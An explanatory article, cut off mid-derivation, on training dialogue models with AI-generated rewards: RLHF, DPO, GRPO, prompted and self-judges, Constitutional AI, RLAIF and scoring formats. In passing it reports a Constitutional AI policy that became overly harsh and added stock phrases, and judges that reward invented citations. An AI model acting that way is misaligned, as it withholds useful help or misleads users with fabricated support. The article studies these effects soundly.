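# Using a language model's own judgments as reward signals for training dialogue systems

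## Policies, rewards and judges in the training of a dialogue model

A dialogue model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model trained to answer people in conversation. In part of the training, the model learns to imitate good answers. In much of the rest, it produces several replies to one message, each reply receives a grade, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make replies like the highly graded ones more probable. The grades can come from people, a program that checks answers, another model, or the dialogue model itself.

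*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" as an example of a brainstorming request. Suppose a model answers it four times. The first reply lists five sensible, generic tips. The second groups its five ideas by whether the user may have lost interest in the tasks, the colleagues or the pay. The third offers six ideas instead of five. The fourth is long and warm, and it cites a psychological study that does not exist. A career counsellor might choose the second reply and a user in a hurry the first, while a grader who never checks citations might well choose the fourth. There is no answer key for choosing among them, but training requires a judgment, usually in the form of a number.

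In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses rewards instead of correct examples, the model is called the policy when it writes replies. Given a conversation $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every possible reply $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The four answers are candidate replies sampled from this distribution. The reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good a reply is, and the model is trained to raise the average reward.

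A model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) therefore treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. When the only reward arrives at the last token, there is just one number for the whole reply, so the reply is usually treated as a single action. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a bandit environment, after the one-armed bandit in a casino. The model receives a prompt, replies and gets a reward, and the episode ends. The reward does not show which sentence earned it, and it reflects the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation only if the grader considered that effect.

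### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In the standard pipeline, people decide indirectly which reply is best. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this pipeline to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.

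Labelers next ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst for each of some 33,000 further prompts. A ranking of four replies yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, so each ranking provides a good deal of data without requiring the labeler to write anything.

The comparisons then served to train a reward model. This is a copy of the fine-tuned language model in which a layer with a single number as output replaces the layer that produces word probabilities. Its training rests on an assumption about paired choices known as the Bradley–Terry model, which says that the gap between two rewards fixes the odds that a person prefers one reply to the other:

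$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred reply, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\phi$ is the weights of the reward model. A gap of 0 between the two replies' scores means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring reply, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Training adjusts $\phi$ to maximize the probability of the labelers' actual choices. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary.

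The reward estimates human preferences, but the labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%.

In the last step the policy trains against the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

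$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and replies $y$ that the current policy $\pi_\theta$ writes to them. The reward $r_\phi(x,y)$ comes from the reward model, whose weights $\phi$ are now fixed. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting point, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own replies. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. If the policy is ten times as likely as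 the reference to write a given reply, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the penalty for that reply is $2.3\beta$.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. Without it, the policy could drift toward replies unlike any that the labelers compared, where the reward model's output is unreliable. The penalty also preserves variety, since a policy trained on reward alone tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Labelers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model trained with the penalty, which has 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the original GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many.

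### Three ways to use a reward or a preference

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the method that InstructGPT used for this last step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for simulated robots and video games. The policy writes a batch of replies, and each token receives an advantage $A_t$, which says how much better or worse things turned out than expected. (The expectation comes from a critic, a learned estimate of future reward.) Training then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others, by maximizing the average of

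$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good token that had a probability of 10% gains nothing from rising above 12% in one round, and a bad one gains nothing from falling below 8%. The limit matters because the same batch serves for several updates, and the evidence about a reply goes stale as the policy changes. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all.

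Direct preference optimization, or DPO, needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solved for the reward, the same equation gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels in the gap between two replies, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only gaps. The policy can thus stand in for the reward model, and training minimizes

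$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

over a set of preference pairs, each made of a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. At the start the policy equals the reference, both logarithms are zero, and every pair stands at even odds. Each step raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, with most force on the pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. For the career question it would be enough to know that the sorted list beats the invented study, with no number attached to either. The weakness, as Pan and colleagues note, is that a fixed set of pairs does not follow the policy as it changes.

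Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, keeps the clipping of PPO and drops the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, gives the reason: the critic is typically another network about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ replies to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and compares each with the group:

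$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If the four career replies earn 4, 6, 4 and 2, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. Every token in the reply with the sorted list then gets an advantage of about +1.4, every token in the reply with the invented study gets about −1.4, and tokens in the other two get zero. A group whose replies all score the same provides no learning signal, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. The original method and the version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) retain the penalty for diverging from the reference policy. *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* (2025), two later recipes for mathematical reasoning, omit it to encourage exploration.

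Leaving it out is easier to defend when the reward keeps its meaning however far the model moves from its starting point. *Reasoning Curriculum* rewards only correctness, which is a verifiable reward because it comes from a check outside any model's opinion, such as a known answer to a sum or a test that code must pass. None of the three methods depends on where its numbers or preferences come from. Pan and colleagues likewise observe that human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards generally differ mainly in what the reward means and much less in the algorithm. A developer can therefore change the source of the grades and keep the rest of the training method the same.

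### The prompted judge

One source of rewards is a judge, a language model prompted with the conversation, a reply to assess and instructions on what to look for. It writes a justification and then gives a score. In another common form, the judge is given two replies and chooses between them after writing its justification. The judge needs no new output layer and often no special training, and a developer can change its criteria by rewriting the prompt.

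*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of a written judgment by GPT-4. Two small models had answered a question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, and the user then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. GPT-4 wrote that the first reply was repetitive and lacked clear examples, while the second was more helpful because it gave three, on interest rates, inflation and employment. Unlike a reward model's score alone, the written judgment lets a reader see the reasons for the verdict and catch mistakes in them. For example, GPT-4 also described the second reply as accurate, although it includes the claim that the purchases may push mortgage rates up, when they normally push them down.

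Judges vary in how much they write before deciding. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, includes one prompt under which the judge only picks the better reply and another under which it writes its own answer, analyses both replies, and then decides.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with those of 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students, on 80 two-turn questions. On first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The figures drop to 66% and 63% when the count includes ties and cases where GPT-4 reversed its choice after the two replies swapped places. On questions of taste and helpfulness, then, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. It was much worse at grading mathematics. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings, and in 3 of 20 when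 the prompt also contained an answer it had worked out beforehand.

Laboratories have three reasons to want such a judge in training, and the most obvious is cost. InstructGPT needed a team of screened and trained contractors, and Zheng and colleagues describe human evaluation as "exceptionally slow and costly". *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes the size and quality of human preference data as a bottleneck in training on human preferences.

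A reward model that is frozen during policy training has to score replies less and less like those it learned from, because the policy keeps changing. *DeepSeekMath* also notes that an old reward model may no longer suffice, so it keeps training the reward model on new samples from the policy, mixing in 10% of older data. If the reward model learns from human preferences, each such update requires another round of labels.

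Verifiable rewards avoid both the cost of labeling and the problem of a reward model going out of date, but they cover little of what people ask a dialogue model to do. A request for ideas on reviving a stale career, for example, has no answer key that a program could use to check the response. In the data of Ouyang and colleagues, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of prompts, while classification and question answering, the tasks that are easiest to score automatically, made up about 18%.

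A prompted judge costs less and can grade a reply that has no reference answer, but a judge built on a fixed model is still frozen and does not improve as the policy does. For the judge to improve too, training the policy must also train the judge, and the most direct way to arrange that is to use one network for both. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the model writes candidate replies, grades them and trains on the grades, and the refined model does the grading in the next round. The same weights then produce both the four career replies and the grades that determine which of them training makes more probable.

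## When a judgment counts as the model's own

How well a judge catches a policy's errors depends largely on how similar the two models are. Suppose a policy invents psychological studies because it cannot distinguish real citations from plausible fakes. A judge with the same weights will probably accept an invented study, while a model with a different training history has a better chance of catching it.

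Let $\theta_t$ be the policy's weights after $t$ updates, so that reinforcement learning begins with $\theta_0$. The grades can come from five sources:

- A different model, often a much larger one. Its weights stay fixed while the policy trains, and developers can change only its prompt.
- A model of the same size. The policy then gets no help from a larger network, but two networks with equally many parameters can still have learned different things. The judge's weights stay fixed here too.
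- A frozen copy of the starting policy, with weights $\theta_0$ throughout. Judge and policy are identical at the first update and grow apart after it.
- The current policy, with weights $\theta_t$. Each update can change the judge's standards along with the replies.
- A reward model distilled from the policy's own verdicts. The starting policy compares many pairs of replies, and a separate network learns to predict the results. Its scores change only if developers collect new verdicts and retrain it.

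In the strict sense, a self-judge is a model with the policy's current weights or a recent copy of them. A frozen copy of the starting policy therefore qualifies only early in training. A distilled reward model imitates the policy's past judgments and adds its own errors, so its scores reflect the policy's judgment only indirectly.

### Separate scorers in early dialogue systems

Early dialogue systems used separate networks to write replies and to score them. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, modelled their reward on the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine's conversation from a human's. A generator network replied to lines from film and television subtitles. A second network, the discriminator, estimated the probability that a human had written the reply, and this probability was the generator's reward. A third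 network, the critic, estimated the reward, and the algorithm subtracted this estimate from the actual reward.

The discriminator also kept learning, with five updates for every update of the generator. Each update used human replies as positive examples and the generator's replies as negative ones. The grades therefore changed during training, but they came from a network trained only to tell the generator's replies from human ones.

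The generator was hard to train without human writing. When it learned from the reward alone, training broke down within a few hours. Li and colleagues explain that a low reward marks a reply as bad but provides no example of a good one, and random sampling almost never finds one. They solved this by also training the generator directly on the human replies, in effect giving each a reward of 1. On a sample of 200 messages, crowdworkers preferred the resulting system's reply 62% of the time and an earlier system's 18% of the time. The rest were ties.

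Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, applied reinforcement learning to the scorer. Their entry for Amazon's Alexa Prize, a university chatbot competition, had 22 response models that ranged from templates to neural networks. The learned policy only selected from the responses these models produced. The team collected 200,000 labels from crowdworkers.

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that came closer to assessing itself. The chatbot estimated how satisfied the user was with its last reply, largely from the user's reaction, such as "What are you talking about?" It made this estimate with separate parameters trained on 1,000 examples that people had rated. If the estimate was above 0.5, the user's message became a new example for the chatbot to imitate. If it was below, the chatbot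 apologized, asked what it should have said, and learned to predict the answer.

The chatbot chose its replies from a list, and its accuracy was how often it picked the real human reply out of 20 options. Training on 20,000 examples from conversations between people gave an accuracy of 30.3%. Adding 60,000 imitated messages and 60,000 pieces of feedback raised it to 39.7%.

The purer forms of self-judgment that Hancock and colleagues tried worked poorly. They tested whether the chatbot's uncertainty about its next reply could predict its mistakes. Uncertainty reached an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.84 for the satisfaction estimate, which is based on the user's reaction. F1 accounts for both missed mistakes and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. They also trained the chatbot on its own replies that the satisfaction estimate had approved, and accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. Training on unfiltered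 replies lowered it to 19.3%, so the estimate removed some bad examples but far too few.

One explanation for the chatbot's failure to recognize good replies is that bad replies provoke a few recognizable reactions, whereas a good reply just leads to normal conversation. To recognize a good reply, the chatbot would have to identify a suitable next message, which is the skill it was being trained to learn. The chatbot was tiny by later standards, so its failure is weak evidence about a model that can explain its judgments in writing. Anyone who uses a model to judge its own replies still has to address this objection.

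### Constitutional AI

Three years later, language models could criticize a reply in words. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used this ability to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. The "constitution" is a short list of written principles. They started with an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback only to be helpful, so it tended to go along with harmful requests.

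In the first stage, the assistant corrects its own replies. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The assistant then receives a prewritten instruction to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal about its reply, and it answers that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be against the law. Next it receives an instruction to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against the idea. The assistant critiques and revises its reply four times for each prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. It sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so Bai and colleagues added examples of both to the prompt.

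They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised replies and on ordinary helpful replies from the original assistant. The fine-tuned model learned to give the improved answer at once. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. With larger models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well.

The second stage replaces the human labeler in the standard pipeline:

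1. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to a harmful prompt.
2. A "feedback model" reads the conversation, a principle from a second set of 16, and the two replies as options A and B. One principle asks which reply a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
3. The probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the two options become the label. If A gets 0.3 and B gets 0.1, the label is 75% for A.
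4. A preference model, which is another name for a reward model, learns from 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.
5. The fine-tuned model trains by reinforcement learning against the preference model's scores.

Bai and colleagues also let the feedback model reason in writing before it chose between two replies. The reasoning usually stated which reply was better, so the model's probabilities were then close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited the probabilities used as labels to between 40% and 60%, because the trained policy gave more extreme replies without the limit.

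Only the critiques are self-judgment in the strict sense, because the same weights produce both the reply and the critique. Even so, the critiques lead to text that a different copy of the network learns to imitate, not to a reward. In the comparisons, the fine-tuned model writes the replies and the judge is normally a plain pretrained model, or the original helpful assistant when the judge reasons in writing. Bai and colleagues describe the labels as coming from "the language model itself" in one place and from "an independent model" in another, and the second description fits better. The reward in the last step comes from the preference model, which combines AI verdicts with human choices. Bai and colleagues left updating this model with new AI comparisons, as the policy changes, to later work.

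Crowdworkers who talked to the finished model rated it as less harmful than an assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favors the constitutional model, however, because crowdworkers were told to prefer a reply that explains its objection to one that dodges the question. The human harmlessness labels were collected when workers simply picked the less harmful reply, which had rewarded dodging. With too much training, the constitutional model also became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts.

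### AI labels against human labels

Bai and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results do not isolate the effect of AI labels. At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) directly compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using the PaLM 2 family of language models. The policy was always a PaLM 2 XS, the smallest size in the study.

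In the main experiment, the judge was PaLM 2 L, which is much larger than the model being trained. It read a text and two replies, usually wrote an explanation, and then gave probabilities for "1" and "2", the labels of the replies. Models tend to favor a reply because of its position, so Lee and colleagues repeated each comparison in the reverse order and averaged the two results. They trained a reward model to predict these averages, then used it to train the policy. A parallel run used human preferences instead. The table shows how often human raters preferred the trained policy to the fine-tuned model it started from.

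| Source of the grades | How they reach the policy | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Reward model | 73% | 64% |
| PaLM 2 L | Reward model | 71% | 63% |
| PaLM 2 XS | Reward model | 68% | not reported |
| PaLM 2 XS | Score used directly as reward | 74% | 66% |

The small gaps between the human labels and PaLM 2 L's are not statistically significant, and raters who saw the two policies side by side liked them equally. On a third task, replying to provocative or dangerous messages, raters found 88% of replies harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either kind of training. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Both kinds of training made replies longer, which can sway raters, but the advantage over the starting model remained after correcting for length.

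A much larger judge may pass on its greater ability, so the third row of the table matters more for self-judgment. With PaLM 2 XS, a judge no larger than the policy, the win rate on summaries fell only from 71% to 68%, and this difference is not significant either. That is surprising because, on pairs of summaries where people had a clear preference, PaLM 2 XS agreed with them only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L and the 50% expected by chance. Its errors may have partly canceled out over many comparisons while its weak preference for better summaries added up, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

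"RLAIF vs. RLHF" also notes that its same-size experiment is not strictly self-improvement, because the judge and the policy were trained differently. The judge was a PaLM 2 XS with general instruction tuning, while the policy started from a PaLM 2 XS fine-tuned on summaries from Reddit.

The version in the last row has no reward model. The judge rates each new reply from 1 to 10 during training, and the rescaled rating is the reward. Raters preferred its summaries to those from the same-size version with a reward model 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because a reward model copies the judge imperfectly and goes out of date as the policy changes. The drawback is that the judge has to rate every reply during training, whereas a reward model needs the judge only once, to label its data.

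For helpful dialogue, the direct judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. The policy trained on the judge's scores beat the starting policy 66% of the time. Lee and colleagues call this a strict case of self-improvement, which is fair in that neither a stronger model nor a human preference supplied the reward. Because the judge was a frozen copy, the experiment shows that a model's verdicts at one moment can improve its later replies, but not whether those verdicts would have stayed reliable if the judge had changed too.

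### From frozen copies to current weights

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model starts from human-written seed examples, and each newly trained version grades the next round of replies. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 are larger systems in which one network both writes and evaluates. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model from 2022, also scored its own replies, but the scores were used to filter and rank them, not as a reward for reinforcement learning.

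Researchers also still use a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions about what people feel, mean, intend or prefer, without using correct answers in the rewards. When the frozen copy judged the candidate answers directly, scores rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points on three benchmarks and fell by 2.7 points on a fourth, a test of humor recognition.

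Their own method uses the same frozen judge but gives it a different task. Suppose two answers disagree on whether "Nice job" is praise or sarcasm. The frozen model writes tests to tell them apart, such as whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words, and checks each test against the recording. The answer with the best balance of supporting over contradicting evidence gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Training with these rewards raised scores by 3.2 to 30.7 points across the four benchmarks.

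The tests also changed as the policy produced new answers, while the judge's weights stayed fixed. In a single training run on a benchmark about following users' preferences, new tests led to a score of 77.8%, compared with 46.6% for tests fixed at the start. A frozen judge can therefore still give a useful signal as the policy changes, at least when the tests change too. Most of these tasks have a labeled correct answer, though, so the gains may not carry over to open conversation, where several replies can be good.

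### Where people still enter

"No human labels" usually means no human labels for one property at one stage of training. In Constitutional AI, that property is harmlessness, and people still supplied about 43% of the comparisons used to train the preference model.

| Experiment | Instructions | Examples | Preferences | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Two sets of 16 principles | Sample critiques, revisions and comparisons | 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness | 42,496 harmful and 135,296 helpful prompts |
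| Lee and colleagues, summaries, PaLM 2 L as judge | Labeling instructions | Reddit summaries for fine-tuning | Human choices, used to select the judge's prompt | Reddit posts |
| Lee and colleagues, dialogue, frozen copy as judge | Rating instructions | Data for the starting model's instruction tuning | None in the reward | Conversations from a human preference dataset |
| Ong and colleagues, frozen copy as judge | Instructions for writing and checking tests | Data behind the starting model | None in the reward | Recordings, texts and questions from benchmarks |

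The written principles have the most influence per word. A human label affects one pair of replies, whereas each of the 16 principles in Constitutional AI's second stage governed about 11,400 comparisons on average. When the policy overreacted to harmful prompts, Bai and colleagues rewrote principles to discourage accusatory replies, and the policy's behavior seemed to improve. They admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and think a wider group of people should choose them in future.

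Human influence on the choice of a judge's prompt is easier to overlook. Lee and colleagues tried eleven prompts for judging summaries and measured how often the verdicts matched human preferences. Agreement ranged from 69.8% to 78.0%, and they used the best prompt to produce the training labels. They did not train the reward model in that run on any human preferences, but they had used thousands of them to help choose the judge's prompt.

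People also decide whether the method has worked. Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons to evaluate Bai and colleagues' models, and every percentage in the table of win rates comes from human raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, describes AI feedback as a stand-in for the probability that a person would prefer one reply to another. Checking how closely it matches that probability requires human data, and according to the review, many systems keep some human supervision to anchor quality. Ong and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own judgments can entrench its initial assumptions, and that removing annotators takes away one safeguard against this.

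## Turning a judgment into a reward number

A training algorithm needs a number or a preference, so it cannot use a verdict such as "clear, but the cited study looks doubtful". Developers can get one in several ways, and the resulting numbers measure different things.

| Form | Where the number comes from | What a high number means |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | The judge reads one reply and writes a grade | The reply meets the judge's standard |
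| Probability-weighted score | The average of all possible grades, weighted by the judge's probability for each | The same, on a finer scale |
| Pairwise win rate | The judge compares each reply with the others in its group | The reply beats the others, which may all be poor |
| Rubric | The judge grades separate criteria, and a program adds up the points | The reply passes the listed checks |
| Agreement | A program or a model looks for the most common answer | Other samples gave the same answer |
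| Likelihood | A language model's probabilities for the tokens of the reply | The text is predictable to that model |

Agreement and likelihood can be computed without having a model judge whether the reply is good, so they are not evaluations in the ordinary sense.

### Single scores

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge is the same Llama 2 70B model that writes the replies. It reads a question and one reply, then awards a total of up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It justifies the total in at most 100 words before stating it. Because the judge's output is sampled, the same reply can get a 4 on one reading and a 3 on the next. The researchers therefore had the model score each of four candidate replies three times and averaged each reply's scores.

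Suppose the scores are as follows. The last two columns show how GRPO would treat them, with a group mean of 3.58 and a standard deviation of about 0.6.

| Reply | Scores | Mean | Minus group mean | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| B | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | +0.75 | +1.26 |
| C | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 | −0.92 | −1.54 |
| D | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | +0.08 | +0.14 |

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* uses DPO, so it pairs the best reply, B, with the worst, C. It ignores A and D, as well as the size of the gap between B's and C's mean scores. If the best and worst mean scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair. GRPO uses all four replies, though A and D barely affect the update here.

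Averaging matters because only the first reading, used alone, would put B as the single best and C as the single worst. The second would tie B and D for best and A and C for worst, and the third would tie A and B for best and C and D for worst.

A five-point scale is also of little use if the judge keeps giving the same grade. When one version of the model was trained without examples of how to evaluate replies, its scores typically converged to 4, and some did not follow the required format. It produced 541 usable pairs in the first round, compared with 3,964 for the version trained with such examples.

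A probability-weighted score makes the scale finer without repeated sampling. Before the judge writes its grade, it has a probability $p(k)$ for each possible grade $k$, and the reward is the average

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k)$$

If the judge gives a reply a 3 with probability 10%, a 4 with 60% and a 5 with 30%, the reward is the probability-weighted average, 4.2. A second reply with the probabilities for 3 and 5 swapped gets 3.8. The most likely grade is 4 in both cases, so the two replies would often get the same reward if the judge wrote a single score.

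This number combines the judge's grade with its uncertainty, so a judge that puts all its probability on 3 produces the same reward as one that splits it evenly between 1 and 5. The method is also less useful when the judge writes a justification first, because the justification may already determine the grade, as it usually did for the pairwise verdicts in Constitutional AI. Sampling several justifications, as in the example above, captures more of the uncertainty.

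### The wording of the prompt

The five-point prompt replaced an earlier project's prompt, which also asked for brief reasoning and a score from 1 to 5. The earlier prompt described each grade in a paragraph, and the model had to pick the description that fitted best. The new prompt had the model add one point for each condition the reply met.

They tried both on the same model, which had so far been trained only on examples of good answers. They measured how well its scores matched human rankings of replies to the same question.

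| | Multiple-choice prompt | Additive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order as the human ranking | 26.6% | 65.1% |
| Questions with the whole ranking right | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| Spearman rank correlation | −0.18 | 0.25 |

Tied scores may explain part of the shortfall below 50%, but the negative correlation shows that the multiple-choice prompt tended to give higher scores to replies that people ranked lower. Training on those scores would have pushed the policy toward those replies. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* suggests this happened because the model had difficulty breaking the multiple-choice question into smaller questions about separate aspects of the reply. The additive prompt already divided the question this way.

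The gap of 38.5 points is far larger than the spread of about 8 points that Lee and colleagues found among eleven prompts for judging summaries. It comes from one old model, and a more capable judge may well depend less on the wording. Still, the same model, with the same knowledge, produced both columns, so a low score for a self-judge can reflect a bad question as much as a lack of ability. Developers need some human rankings to tell which.

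Even in the better prompt, none of the five conditions requires the reply to be true, and this omission matters for training. The career advice with the invented study might earn the fifth point, which goes to a reply "reflecting expert knowledge".

### Win rates

A judge that compares two replies doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means. *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to train a model that answers multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. For each question, the model writes eight answers, each with its reasoning. A recent copy of the model then listens to the recording, reads two of the answers and decides which has the better reasoning. Fan and colleagues call this copy a "critic", but it compares finished texts, as a judge does.

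A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The reward for reply $i$ is its average result against the other $K-1$ candidates:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij}\in\{0,\ 0.5,\ 1\}$$

If a judge's choices followed the mean scores in the worked example, B would win all three comparisons and get a reward of 1, while C would lose all three and get 0. A and D would each beat C, lose to B and tie with each other, so each would get 0.5. Subtracting the group mean of 0.5 gives 0 for A, +0.5 for B, −0.5 for C and 0 for D. With single scores, C was further below the mean than B was above it. The win rate removes that difference because it counts every win equally, whatever the margin.

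The two replies' scores in each comparison add up to 1, provided the verdict does not depend on their order. The group average is therefore always 0.5, whether the replies are all excellent or all useless. This matters little for GRPO, which subtracts the group average anyway, but it means developers cannot use the average reward to tell whether the policy is improving. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 28 pairs for 8 replies to 2,016 pairs for 64.

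Fan and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and add the win rate with equal weight. The win rate can then distinguish a correct answer reached by careful reasoning from one reached by luck. But a wrong answer whose reasoning wins every comparison gets the same reward as a correct answer whose reasoning loses every one.

On MMAU, a test of audio understanding, the model scored 76.1% after training with both rewards and 74.6% with only the reward for correct answers. Fan and colleagues also tried comparing each candidate with fixed reasoning from another model, which gave 74.9%. Other candidates from the same group may be more informative comparisons because they stay close to the policy's current level. Each figure comes from a single training run, so gaps of about a point are weak evidence.

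### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of checks. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, define each criterion by a weight, a description, the elements a reply must contain, some expected keywords and a method of verification. The judge awards between zero and $w_j$ points on criterion $j$, and the reward is the share of available points that the reply earns:

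$$r = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j, \qquad 0\le s_j\le w_j, \qquad W=\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j$$

A rubric for the career question might give 1 point for exactly five ideas, 2 for ideas that address different causes of the problem, and 3 for making no false claims. The reward is the total divided by 6. The reply that groups its ideas by cause earns all 6 points, for a reward of 1. The generic list earns 4 points (0.67), and the list of six ideas earns 3 (0.5). If the reply with the invented study contains five generic ideas, its reward is 0.17 when the judge recognizes that the study is fake and 0.67 when it does not. The rubric makes the judge look for false claims, but the judge may still lack the knowledge to recognize them.

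Bhattarai and colleagues addressed that problem by giving the judge more information than the policy. They used a large model to write about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, saw only the question. The judge, a frozen GPT-OSS-20B, also saw the source passage. Because the judge and policy were different models, the experiment tested rubrics rather than self-judgment, although a self-judge could use the same format.

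They also give a statistical argument for splitting the score. Let the judge's error on each criterion, measured as a share of that criterion's points, be random with variance $\tau^2$. If the errors are independent, the variance of the error in the total reward is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\mathrm{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{W^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

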